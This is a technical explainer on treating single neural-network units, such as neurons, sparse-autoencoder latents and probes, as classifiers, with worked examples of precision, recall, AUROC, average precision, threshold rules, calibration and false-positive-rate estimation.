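# Reading a single network unit as a classifier: scores, thresholds and evaluation

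## Units, labels and scores

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. These steps produce many thousands of intermediate numbers, and researchers who study the inside of networks often look for a pattern in a single one. Suppose a number is high on French text and low on nearly everything else. A researcher can treat it as a score for the concept "this text is French", pick a cut-off, and count how often the score agrees with labels that people have assigned. This treats one part of the network as a classifier, a procedure that sorts inputs into those that have a property and those that lack it. But nobody trained this part of the network to recognise French, so the researcher has to justify each choice of cut-off, labels and measure of agreement.

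*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" as a general word for anything in a network that gives a single number per input. This includes neurons, the channels of image networks and several constructions that researchers add afterwards. The number is called the unit's activation. For text, a unit usually has one activation per token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Researchers read single units to name what a unit responds to, to find where in a network a concept is represented, or to get a detector that takes little compute and that a person can inspect.

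### What a unit computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and revises it layer by layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers work on each token separately. The neurons are in the feed-forward layers. In the older design, neuron $i$ has a vector of input weights $k_i$ and a vector of output weights $v_i$. It takes the dot product of $k_i$ with the token's vector $x$, usually adds a constant $b_i$, and passes the result through a fixed curve $\sigma$, the activation function:

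$$h_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The layer then adds $h_i v_i$ to the token's vector. The dot product is large when $x$ points in much the same direction as $k_i$, so $h_i$ measures how much of that direction is present. T5-Base, a Google text model, has 3,072 such neurons in each of 24 layers, or 73,728 in all.

The choice of $\sigma$ matters a good deal when $h_i$ is used as a score. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(z, 0)$, turns every negative input into zero. With random weights, about half the inputs are negative, and Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that about half of the activations in an untrained T5 were zero. After training, only 3.0% of activations were nonzero in T5-Base, and 6.3% in an image transformer that they had switched to ReLU so that they could count the zeros. Dead neurons do not explain this, because when they followed each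 neuron of one layer over 409,600 token positions, every neuron was active at least once, though about 93.5% were active less than 10% of the time.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed a smoother curve, $z\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It gives 0.84 at $z = 1$, −0.16 at $z = -1$ and about −0.004 at $z = -3$. A GELU neuron that is effectively off therefore outputs a small negative number, and two "off" tokens almost never tie. Their order means little, but a metric based only on ranks still counts it. As $z$ decreases, the curve dips to about −0.17 and then climbs back towards zero, so a token at $z = -3$ gets a higher activation than one at $z = -1$, although it is further from the direction of the input weights.

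Newer models mostly use gated neurons, which *Prox* (2026) describes as having largely superseded both ReLU and GELU layers. The most common variant, SwiGLU, is in Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral. A gated neuron takes two dot products with the token's vector, a gate value $g$ and an input value $u$, and multiplies them after bending the first:

$$h = \mathrm{Swish}(g) \cdot u, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

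With $g = 3$, the activation is about 5.7 when $u = 2$ and about −5.7 when $u = -2$. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that strong activations of a gated neuron can have either sign. Anyone who looks only for high values may therefore miss a neuron that is strongly negative on French. The sign is a convention, because flipping the signs of both the input weights and the output weights of such a neuron, while leaving the gate alone, doesn't change what the network computes.

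Gated neurons also rarely give exact zeros. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, describe models with many activations near zero but none exactly zero. Some models still use ReLU-type activations, however. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of feed-forward activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses the square of the ReLU. Whether a neuron's scores contain large blocks of ties therefore depends on the model.

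In a convolutional network for images, the usual unit is a channel. A small filter slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position, followed by an activation function, so each channel produces a grid of numbers. The last block of ResNet-50, an image classifier, has 2,048 channels on a 7-by-7 grid, which gives 49 numbers per channel for each image. A label for the whole image requires a single score per channel, and combining the 49 numbers into one is called pooling. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, pooled each channel of ResNet-50 over height and width. Text also requires pooling when a label applies to a whole passage but the activations are for individual tokens.

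### Latents and probes

A single word often can't describe what a neuron responds to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs like these is called polysemantic. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

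A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to recover such combinations. It takes the activations $x$ of one layer and rewrites them as a sum of directions $d_i$ from a large learned set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a learned weight matrix and $b$, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. Each $f_i$ is a latent, and its value on a token is that latent's activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the latents' activations, so most latents are zero on most tokens. Bricken and colleagues started from a layer of 512 neurons, trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion samples of its activations, and examined one set of 4,096 latents closely. Training uses no labels. A latent comes to match "French" because a French direction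 helps to reconstruct the layer, and a person or another model names it afterwards. The ReLU in the formula also makes exact zeros possible again, even if the original model's neurons have none.

A linear probe, introduced by Alain and Bengio, instead starts with a label and trains a linear classifier to predict it from all of a layer's activations. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe computes $w \cdot a + b$, where $a$ is the vector of activations, and training chooses $w$ and $b$ to separate positive from negative examples. Training the probe does not change the network. Alain and Bengio trained probes at different depths of ResNet-50, and the error on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block, although the network's own training had directly pushed only the final layer to be linearly separable.

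A probe can learn from the labels how to weight thousands of neurons for a concept, whereas a unit's weights were fixed before the labels were used. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses an intermediate method, sparse probes limited to at most $k$ neurons. At $k = 1$, the probe learns only which neuron to use, which sign to give it, and where to put the threshold.

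### The measures, on ten tokens

Each of the $n$ examples has an activation $h$ and a label $y$, where $y = 1$ if the example has the concept and $y = 0$ otherwise. The examples with $y = 1$ form the positive class, and their share of all examples is the prevalence. We choose a threshold $t$ and classify an example as positive if $h > t$. The activation is not a probability and can exceed 1, but the rule uses only the order of the values.

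Take ten tokens, four of them French. The French tokens have activations 4.0, 3.1, 1.2 and 0. The other six have 2.5, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. With $t = 1$, the rule and the labels give four counts, the confusion matrix:

| | French | Not French |
|---|---|---|
| $h > 1$ | 3 true positives | 1 false positive |
| $h \le 1$ | 1 false negative | 5 true negatives |

Precision is the share of positive calls that are correct, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. Recall is the share of positive examples that the rule calls positive, also 3 of 4. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that the rule calls positive, here 1 of 6. Precision and the false positive rate both reflect the same mistake, the token at 2.5, but they have different denominators. When positives are rare, a rule can therefore have low precision even if its false positive rate is low.

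F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P + R)$, which is again 0.75. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values. If the rule labelled all ten tokens positive, precision would be 0.4 and recall 1. Their ordinary average would be 0.7, but F1 would be only 0.57.

All four numbers belong to one threshold. Lowering the threshold past each distinct activation in turn gives every result that this unit can produce on these tokens:

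| Lowest activation called positive | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3.1 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1/6 | 0.57 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1/6 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 2/6 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.57 |

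The last step is a jump because the fourth French token has an activation of exactly zero, as do four of the other tokens, so no threshold separates them. The rule can accept that token only by accepting every token.

AUROC and average precision summarise the whole sweep. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The area has a simpler meaning, which Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists: it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. To compute it, compare every positive with every negative and give 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. Four positives and six negatives make 24 pairs:

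- 4.0 is above all six negatives: 6 points.
- 3.1 is above all six as well: 6 points.
- 1.2 loses to 2.5 and is above the other five: 5 points.
- 0 loses to 2.5 and 0.4, and ties with four zeros: 2 points.

The total is 19, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. Two of the 19 points come from ties. Counting the ties as losses would give 0.71, and counting them as wins would give 0.88, which is a wide range for a single token. On the curve, the half points appear as a straight line across the final jump, and no threshold can reach the points between its ends. In Hanley and McNeil's example, the ties had a different cause. A reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale, and 310 of the 2,958 pairs of a normal and an abnormal scan had equal ratings. The area under the curve was 0.893.

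Average precision follows precision and recall instead. The documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a standard Python library, defines it as a sum with one term per threshold. If threshold $j$ gives precision $P_j$ and recall $R_j$, its term is that precision times the recall gained since the threshold before:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j P_j\,(R_j - R_{j-1})$$

Only the rows where recall rises count. In the table these are the rows for 4.0, 3.1, 1.2 and 0, and each adds 0.25 of recall:

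$$0.25 \times (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.40) = 0.7875$$

or 0.79. The tied token enters with a precision of 0.40, because all five zeros come in together. An area that joins the points of the precision-recall curve by straight lines would be 0.80 here. scikit-learn avoids that method because it can be too optimistic. That AUROC and average precision both round to 0.79 is a coincidence of this example.

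### What the score is for

Naming a unit requires evidence that it is active where the concept is present and inactive elsewhere. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on pets, tested on six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. As a classifier for "dog", it has perfect recall but a precision of 2/3. For "animal", it has perfect precision but a recall of 1/2. Of the three labels, only "pet" gives 1 on both. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because their framework uses the concept to predict the neuron's activity. F1 is the same either way.) A very common check is to show people only the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the name fits. This measures only precision, so "animal" would pass as easily as "pet".

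The choice of negatives matters just as much for naming a unit. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a supposed "politician" neuron. If all the negatives are random tokens, the test cannot show whether the neuron responds to politicians or to people in general, because few random tokens concern people.

Neurons found by searching a network for a concept need to be tested on fresh data, because some can fit a small sample by chance. If four of ten tokens are positive, a neuron with random scores and no ties has a 1 in 210 chance of scoring all four above the other six, which lets a threshold separate them perfectly. Among 73,728 neurons with random, unrelated scores, about 350 would do this. Gurnee and colleagues therefore scored their probes on examples outside the training set. They also used the errors as clues to what a neuron represents. High precision with low recall may point to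 a narrower concept, such as French nouns, while high recall with low precision may mean a broader concept or a polysemantic neuron.

A detector has to work at one fixed threshold on the inputs it will meet in use. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a particular latent among the uses of their method. For that purpose, how many cases the detector misses and how many false alarms it raises matter more than the unit's exact name or whether other units carry the same information. Monitoring a unit takes little extra computation, since the model already computes its neurons' activations and a single latent of this kind adds only one dot product. A person can also look through the tokens on which the unit was active. But a linear probe takes about as much computation to run as a latent, so a unit that misses more cases than a probe at the same rate of false alarms is worth using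 only if it is easier to inspect or needs fewer labels.

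## What an activation says about a label, and where to put the threshold

The probability that a token with an activation of 2 is French depends on how common French is in the text and on how often non-French tokens also reach 2, so the activation alone does not determine it. Bayes' rule combines these quantities, and much about thresholds follows from it.

### From activation to probability

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, and let $p(h \mid 1)$ and $p(h \mid 0)$ be the distributions of activations among positive and negative examples. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an example with activation $h$ is positive:

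$$\Pr(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{\pi\, p(h \mid 1)}{\pi\, p(h \mid 1) + (1-\pi)\, p(h \mid 0)}$$

The probability that the example is negative has the same denominator, with $(1-\pi)\,p(h \mid 0)$ on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and leaves the odds, the ratio of the two probabilities. Odds of 1, or even odds, mean a probability of 50%. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

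$$\log \frac{\Pr(y=1 \mid h)}{\Pr(y=0 \mid h)} = \log \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log \frac{p(h \mid 1)}{p(h \mid 0)}$$

The log prior odds, $\log \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, depend only on the prevalence. The unit's activation affects only the log likelihood ratio, which compares how common that activation is among positives and among negatives. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, use the same identity, without the logarithms, for the scores of any classifier.

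Suppose that the activations of a neuron follow a normal distribution with mean 2 on French tokens and mean 0 on all others, both with variance 1. The constants in the two densities cancel, and the log likelihood ratio is a straight line:

$$\log \frac{p(h \mid 1)}{p(h \mid 0)} = -\frac{(h-2)^2}{2} + \frac{h^2}{2} = 2h - 2$$

Raising $h$ by 1 adds 2 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. If half the tokens are French, the log prior odds are zero and the two labels are equally likely at $h = 1$, midway between the two means. If 1% are French, the log prior odds are $\log(1/99)$, or about −4.6, and $h$ must be 3.3 for the labels to be equally likely.

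| Prevalence | Activation at even odds | Probability of French at $h = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 88% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 45% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.7% |

Every row describes the same neuron. Its AUROC is 0.92 in all of them because AUROC compares a random positive with a random negative, which doesn't depend on prevalence. On a test set with equal numbers of French and other tokens, a threshold of 1 works well, with 84% recall and 84% precision. On text where 1% of tokens are French, the same threshold still gives 84% recall, but precision falls to 5%. Raising the threshold to 3.3 on this text increases precision to 67% but reduces recall to 10%.

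### When one threshold is enough

Using the rule $h > t$ assumes that a higher activation never makes the label less probable. Since the prior odds are the same for every example, this holds whenever $p(h \mid 1)/p(h \mid 0)$ never falls as $h$ rises, a condition called a monotone likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on hypothesis tests, no rule with a given false positive rate has a higher recall than the rule that accepts the examples with the highest likelihood ratios. If the ratio rises with $h$, those are the examples with the highest activations, so no rule that uses only $h$ can do better than a single threshold. Lipton and colleagues do not assume this condition, so their theorem on the best F1 defines the positive region by the likelihood ratio, and that region need not be everything above one value of $h$.

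A polysemantic neuron can easily break the condition. Keep the French tokens at mean 2 with a standard deviation of 1, but give the other tokens a standard deviation of 2, because some of them excite the neuron strongly for unrelated reasons. The log likelihood ratio is now a parabola that opens downwards:

$$\log \frac{p(h \mid 1)}{p(h \mid 0)} = -0.375h^2 + 2h - 1.31$$

With equal numbers of French and non-French tokens, French is the more likely label only for activations between 0.76 and 4.57. A token with an activation of 6 is about 17 times as likely to be non-French as French. Raising the threshold, the usual remedy for false alarms, therefore makes positive calls less accurate here. At 1% prevalence, only about 0.5% of the tokens above 4.57 are French, half the share expected from picking tokens at random. A rule with both a lower and an upper limit can select the middle range, where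 the evidence for French is.

The sign of the activation can cause a different failure. If a gated neuron is strongly negative on French and near zero elsewhere, the likelihood ratio falls as $h$ rises, and reversing the sign of the score fixes this. Reversal doesn't help if French tokens produce both strongly positive and strongly negative activations. Suppose that activations have mean 3 on half of the French tokens, mean −3 on the other half, and mean 0 on non-French tokens, with variance 1 in each group. The AUROC of $h$ is then 0.5, the same as for random scores. The AUROC of $|h|$ is 0.97, and in a balanced sample a token with $|h| = 1.73$ is equally likely to be French or not. A search that ranks neurons by the AUROC of their raw activations would discard this neuron.

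A histogram shows which case applies. The researcher sorts labelled examples into bins by activation and computes the share of positives in each bin. If the share rises and then falls, or is high at both ends, the bin's estimated likelihood ratio is a better score than the activation.

Some evidence suggests that inputs with higher activations are generally more likely to share a label. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents on the outputs of several image and text models. For each latent, they took the images with the highest activations and measured the share that had the most frequent label. For the latents read from one image model, CLIP, this share averaged 0.80 among the top 10 images, 0.64 among the top 100 and 0.53 with no cut-off. Part of this fall is probably an artefact, because the most frequent label in a set of ten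 will often have a high share by luck. An average over thousands of latents is also weak evidence about any one of them, so the histogram is still necessary.

### Exact zeros

A sparse latent is zero on most tokens. Take a latent that is active on 60% of French tokens and on 0.1% of the others, in text where 1% of tokens are French. When it is active, the probability of French rises from 1% to 86%. When it is zero, the probability falls only to 0.4%, because a zero is weak evidence against French, with a likelihood ratio of $0.4/0.999$. The zeros include 40% of the French tokens, so recall can't exceed 60% unless the rule accepts every token, which gives a precision of 1%.

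Tokens with an activation of zero can still differ in the value the autoencoder computes before it applies the ReLU, and a researcher can use that value as the score instead. Training the autoencoder to reconstruct a layer gives no direct reason for the order of the negative values to carry information about French, and only labelled examples can show whether it does.

In some autoencoders a zero is even less informative, since it depends on the other latents. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ latents with the highest values and sets the rest to zero. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues add up each latent's values across the models that the autoencoder reads, keep the $k$ latents with the highest totals, and then apply a ReLU. A latent for French could have a positive value on a token and still be set to zero because $k$ others had larger totals.

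### Threshold rules compared

Researchers choose thresholds in many ways, and the results differ widely even for one well-behaved neuron. The table applies the common rules to the neuron with means 0 and 2, at a prevalence of 1%.

| Rule | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any value above zero | 0 | 0.98 | 50% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Above the mean over all tokens | 0.02 | 0.98 | 49% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
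| Top 5% of tokens | 1.70 | 0.62 | 4.4% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Half the maximum of 1,000 tokens | 1.8 | 0.58 | 3.6% | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Half the maximum of 1 million tokens | 2.9 | 0.18 | 0.2% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| A miss costs 10 false alarms | 2.15 | 0.44 | 1.6% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Highest F1 | 2.47 | 0.32 | 0.7% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.14 | 0.1% | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| A miss costs 1 false alarm | 3.30 | 0.10 | 0.05% | 0.67 | 0.17 |

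Accepting any nonzero value assumes that zero means "absent" and that even the weakest activation means "present". The rule is useless for this neuron, because half of the negative tokens have activations above zero. For the sparse latent described above, it gives 86% precision and 60% recall, which is reasonable for a rule that needs no labels. It would do much worse on a latent with many weak activations on unrelated text.

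Some studies of language-model neurons use the mean activation as the threshold, but the mean depends on the mix of examples. In a balanced sample, this neuron's mean is 1, which is also the point of even odds because the two groups are equally common and have equal spread. At 1% prevalence, the mean falls to 0.02, while the point of even odds rises to 3.3. For a latent that is zero on nearly every token, the mean is barely above zero, so using it as the threshold differs little from accepting any nonzero value.

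A threshold set as a share of the maximum activation depends on the sample size, because the largest value in a sample tends to grow with the sample. For this neuron, half the maximum is typically about 1.8 after 1,000 tokens and 2.9 after a million, which cuts the recall from 58% to 18%. A single extreme token can also move the threshold. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule, counting a neuron in a small language model as "firing" when its activation exceeds half the maximum observed in the training data. The labels there come from the neuron, and the predictor is a graph of tokens and contexts that a program builds to imitate it. Any precision or recall for the graph therefore holds only for that definition of firing, which leaves out everything the neuron does at lower activations.

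Setting the threshold at a top quantile, a common choice in studies of image networks, fixes the share of examples the unit accepts, whatever their labels, and so limits precision and recall. If 1% of tokens are French, a unit that accepts 5% of tokens can't exceed 20% precision, and one that accepts 0.5% can't exceed 50% recall. The rule needs no labels and makes units with different scales comparable. But when a latent is active on only 0.2% of tokens, the cutoff for the top 1% is zero, so the quantile rule picks out no tokens that the nonzero rule wouldn't.

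Bayes' rule gives the probability $q$ that an example is positive, and the losses from each kind of error determine how high $q$ must be to accept it. If a false alarm has loss $C_{FP}$ and a miss has loss $C_{FN}$, the expected loss is $(1-q)\,C_{FP}$ for accepting the example and $q\,C_{FN}$ for rejecting it. Accepting therefore has the lower expected loss when the odds that the example is positive exceed $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$. With equal losses, the threshold is even odds. The resulting detector is surprisingly poor, with a total error rate of 0.95% at 1% prevalence, against 1% for a rule that never accepts anything. If a miss has ten times the loss of a false alarm, the rule accepts examples with a probability above 1/11, and recall rises from 10% to 44%. The rule needs probabilities that match the data in use, and someone has to state the losses.

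You can choose a threshold for a fixed false positive rate without knowing the prevalence or how much each kind of error matters, using only enough negative examples that resemble those in use. Calculating the precision still requires estimates of the prevalence and the recall. A detector with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 44% when one token in 1,000 is positive, and 7% when one in 10,000 is.

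Grid search chooses a threshold using an existing metric, most often F1. The researcher tries many thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the one that scores best. This assumes that the labelled sample has the same prevalence and the same kinds of negatives as the text on which the unit will run. The best score also tends to overstate performance, because the chosen threshold fits the sample partly by chance, so the researcher has to measure its performance on separate data.

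### The threshold with the highest F1

F1 has its own rule for where the threshold belongs, which Lipton and colleagues derived. Written with counts, F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true positives}}{\text{examples accepted} + \text{actual positives}}$$

Suppose that a rule already accepts some examples, and consider one more, whose probability of being positive is $q$. Accepting it adds $2q$ to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. A fraction rises when the added part, here $2q/1$, is larger than the fraction itself. So the example is worth accepting when $2q$ exceeds the current F1. At the best threshold, where no further change helps, the cut-off on the probability is half the best attainable F1:

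$$q^* = \frac{F_1^*}{2}$$

For the neuron in the table, the best F1 is 0.32, so the rule accepts every token with at least a 16% chance of being French, which means a threshold of $h = 2.47$. In a balanced sample, the best F1 is 0.84 and the threshold is $h = 0.84$, where the probability is 42%. The two values of 0.84 match by coincidence. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the probability cut-off is never above 50%.

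This relation holds only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 30% of the examples with a score of 0.3 are positive. For other scores, Lipton and colleagues' general theorem gives a condition on the odds. The best rule accepts an example when the prior odds times the likelihood ratio are at least the rule's Jaccard index, which is the number of true positives divided by the number of examples that are positive, accepted or both.

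Choosing the threshold to maximize F1 makes the treatment of one example depend on all the others in its batch. In a large batch where every other example has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the cut-off is half of that, about 1/3, so an example with a probability of 0.1 is rejected. The same example is accepted if it has the highest probability in its batch. Under the cost rule or a fixed false positive rate, the cut-off does not depend on how well the classifier does on the rest of the batch.

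If a unit carries no information about a concept, every example has the same probability $\pi$ of being positive given the unit's activation. The best strategy for F1 is then to accept every example, which gives an expected F1 of about $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. That is 0.67 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.18 at 10% and 0.02 at 1%. A neuron with an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set may therefore carry no information about the concept. Reports of a maximum F1 should include this baseline.

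Lipton and colleagues met this problem when assigning 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles. Their classifier had lost the rare words that would have identified some rare terms. When they chose thresholds to maximise the average F1 over terms, the system assigned several of these terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of all test documents. The best F1 for "Platypus" was 0.0005, and its threshold was about half of that, as the theory predicts. For "Humans", a common and easy term, the best F1 was 0.92 and the threshold 0.46. If a search through thousands of units sets a separate F1-maximising threshold for each, uninformative units will likewise label a large share of inputs as positive, and an average over concepts can hide this.

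The average F1 score is also biased toward performance on rare concepts. With two concepts at prevalences of 50% and 10%, accepting every input gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, which average 0.42. Lipton and colleagues calculate that detecting the rare concept perfectly would raise the average to 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the common one.

Finding the F1 threshold by grid search is also unusually prone to error. If the scores are random, the right choice is to accept everything, but on a finite sample a threshold that accepts only the top example can look better if that example happens to be positive. Lipton and colleagues show that the chance of this does not shrink as the sample grows until the sample has about $(1-\pi)/\pi^2$ examples, which is 9,900 at a prevalence of 1% and about a million at 0.1%. They simulated the search 10,000 times at each of several prevalences, with a million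 examples in every run. At low prevalences the search often chose thresholds that accepted very few examples, although accepting everything was always correct. They call this a winner's curse, after the auction bidder who wins by overestimating the prize.

### Turning activations into probabilities

The cost rule and the half-F1 rule both need probabilities, and an activation isn't one. The usual remedy is logistic calibration, which fits two numbers, a slope $w$ and an intercept $c$, to labelled examples:

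$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wh + c)}}$$

This makes the log odds linear in $h$, which is exactly right for two normal distributions with equal variance. For the neuron with means 0 and 2, the fit on a large sample gives $w = 2$ and $c = -2 + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$.

The curve rises with $h$ when $w$ is positive, so calibration keeps the ranking, and the AUROC and average precision do not change. Calibration can't separate tied zeros, or rank positives highest when they lie in a middle range of activations. In the middle-range case, the share of positives in each histogram bin estimates the label's probability better than the logistic curve does. For a sparse latent, it is often sensible to estimate one probability for all the zeros and fit a curve only to the nonzero values.

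Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues fitted this formula to single latents of their autoencoders. They used the 432 of 601 labels in a public image collection that had at least 50 positive images. For each label, they chose the latent with the lowest cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gives to the true label. Latents read from CLIP's image model had an average loss of 0.535, compared with 0.637 for an earlier method. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693, so the latents did carry information. However, the comparison with 0.693 makes sense only for balanced labels. At a prevalence of 1%, always predicting 1% gives a loss of 0.056, so a latent with a loss of 0.5 would do far worse than that constant prediction.

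Prevalence also limits how far a fitted curve can travel. The intercept includes the log prior odds of the sample on which the researcher fitted it. A curve from a balanced sample gives the neuron in the example an 88% chance of French at $h = 2$, but in text with 1% French the true figure is 7%. If nothing except the prevalence has changed, the researcher can correct the intercept without new labels by subtracting the old log prior odds and adding the new ones:

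$$c_{\text{new}} = c_{\text{old}} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}}$$

Here that means subtracting 4.6, after which the curve gives 7% again.

The negatives often change too. Suppose the researcher fitted the curve with English as the negative class, at mean 0, but the deployed detector mostly has to distinguish French from Spanish, on which the neuron has a mean of 1. The log likelihood ratio becomes $h - 1.5$ instead of $2h - 2$. The slope has halved, so correcting the intercept is not enough, and the researcher has to refit both on labelled examples from the new text.

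### How many negatives a low false positive rate needs

To keep the false positive rate at 0.1%, the researcher collects negative examples, sorts them by activation and places the threshold so that one in 1,000 lies above it. With 1,000 negatives, the threshold falls between the two highest values, and the actual false positive rate could easily be several times larger or smaller than 0.1%. Even if the threshold is set just above the highest of the 1,000 negatives, there is a 37% chance that the actual rate exceeds 0.1%.

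The precision of the estimated false-alarm rate depends on the number of false alarms. If the expected number is $k$, the count varies by chance by about $\sqrt{k}$. At a true rate of 0.1%, a test on 10,000 fresh negatives would produce about 10 false alarms, give or take 3, or roughly 30%. With 100,000 negatives, the uncertainty falls to 10%. Showing only that the rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 fresh negatives with no false alarms, because $0.999^{3000}$ is just under 0.05. If even one of them is a false alarm, the test no longer shows this with 95% confidence. So 10,000 independent negatives are a sensible minimum for setting the threshold, and 100,000 are better.

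Independent samples are hard to get from text because neighbouring tokens share a topic, an author and often a sentence. A sample of 100,000 tokens from 100 documents therefore carries much less information than one of 100,000 tokens from 100,000 documents. If one unusual document activates the unit on every line, its false alarms are closer to one independent event than to hundreds.

Detectors of AI-written text are whole models rather than single units, but they use the same rule and show how it behaves on new data. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IDEALENS*, built a detector for AI-generated ideas and set its threshold at a false positive rate of 1% on about 80,000 documents labelled as human-written. This put the cut-off at a predicted probability of 86.3%, well above 50%. On other human documents, the false positive rate averaged 0.6% over 19 evaluations and 0.1% across 24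 languages. About 800 calibration documents scored above the threshold, so the sampling error was only about 4% of the target rate, and the lower rates probably reflect a change in the kind of document. A different change could just as well have increased false positives.

Careful threshold placement also cannot make a good classifier out of a score that does not rank the examples. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested fourteen detector configurations on short social-media posts about disasters, half of them generated by a language model. They set the thresholds on posts from other disasters, aiming for a low false positive rate. The AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.52, and the best recall at these thresholds was 3.6%. A random score has a recall equal to its false positive rate at any threshold, so thresholds chosen for a low false positive rate could give only a low recall.

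### The neuron and the ideal observer

Neuroscientists read single cells as classifiers long before anyone did so with artificial networks, and they found a way to judge a cell without choosing one threshold. *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision* (Newsome, Britten and Movshon, 1989) is the first short report, and *The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992) is the full study. Monkeys watched a cloud of flickering dots for two seconds and reported which of two opposite directions it was moving in. The experimenters varied the difficulty by changing the share of dots that moved together. As the monkeys watched, the experimenters recorded a neuron in area MT, a region of the visual cortex where most cells respond to one direction of motion more than to others. The neuron's score was the number of spikes, or electrical pulses, it produced during the two seconds.

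For each difficulty, Britten and colleagues raised a criterion from 0 to 120 spikes in steps of one. At every step they plotted the share of trials above the criterion for motion in the neuron's preferred direction against the share for the opposite direction. This is the ROC curve. The area under it (AUROC) is the share of correct choices expected from an ideal observer, one who makes the best possible use of the spike counts. The observer compares the neuron with an "antineuron" that has the same response properties but prefers the opposite direction, and picks the direction preferred by whichever fired more.

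For one neuron, the area was 0.51 when 0.8% of the dots moved together and 0.99 at 12.8%. Plotting the area against the share of dots moving together gives a "neurometric function", which Britten and colleagues compared with the monkey's success rate in the same trials. The share needed for 82% correct answers was 4.4% for this neuron and 6.1% for the monkey. Across 216 neurons, the ratio of the neuron's share to the monkey's had a geometric mean of 1.19, and for 109 of them the two curves were statistically indistinguishable.

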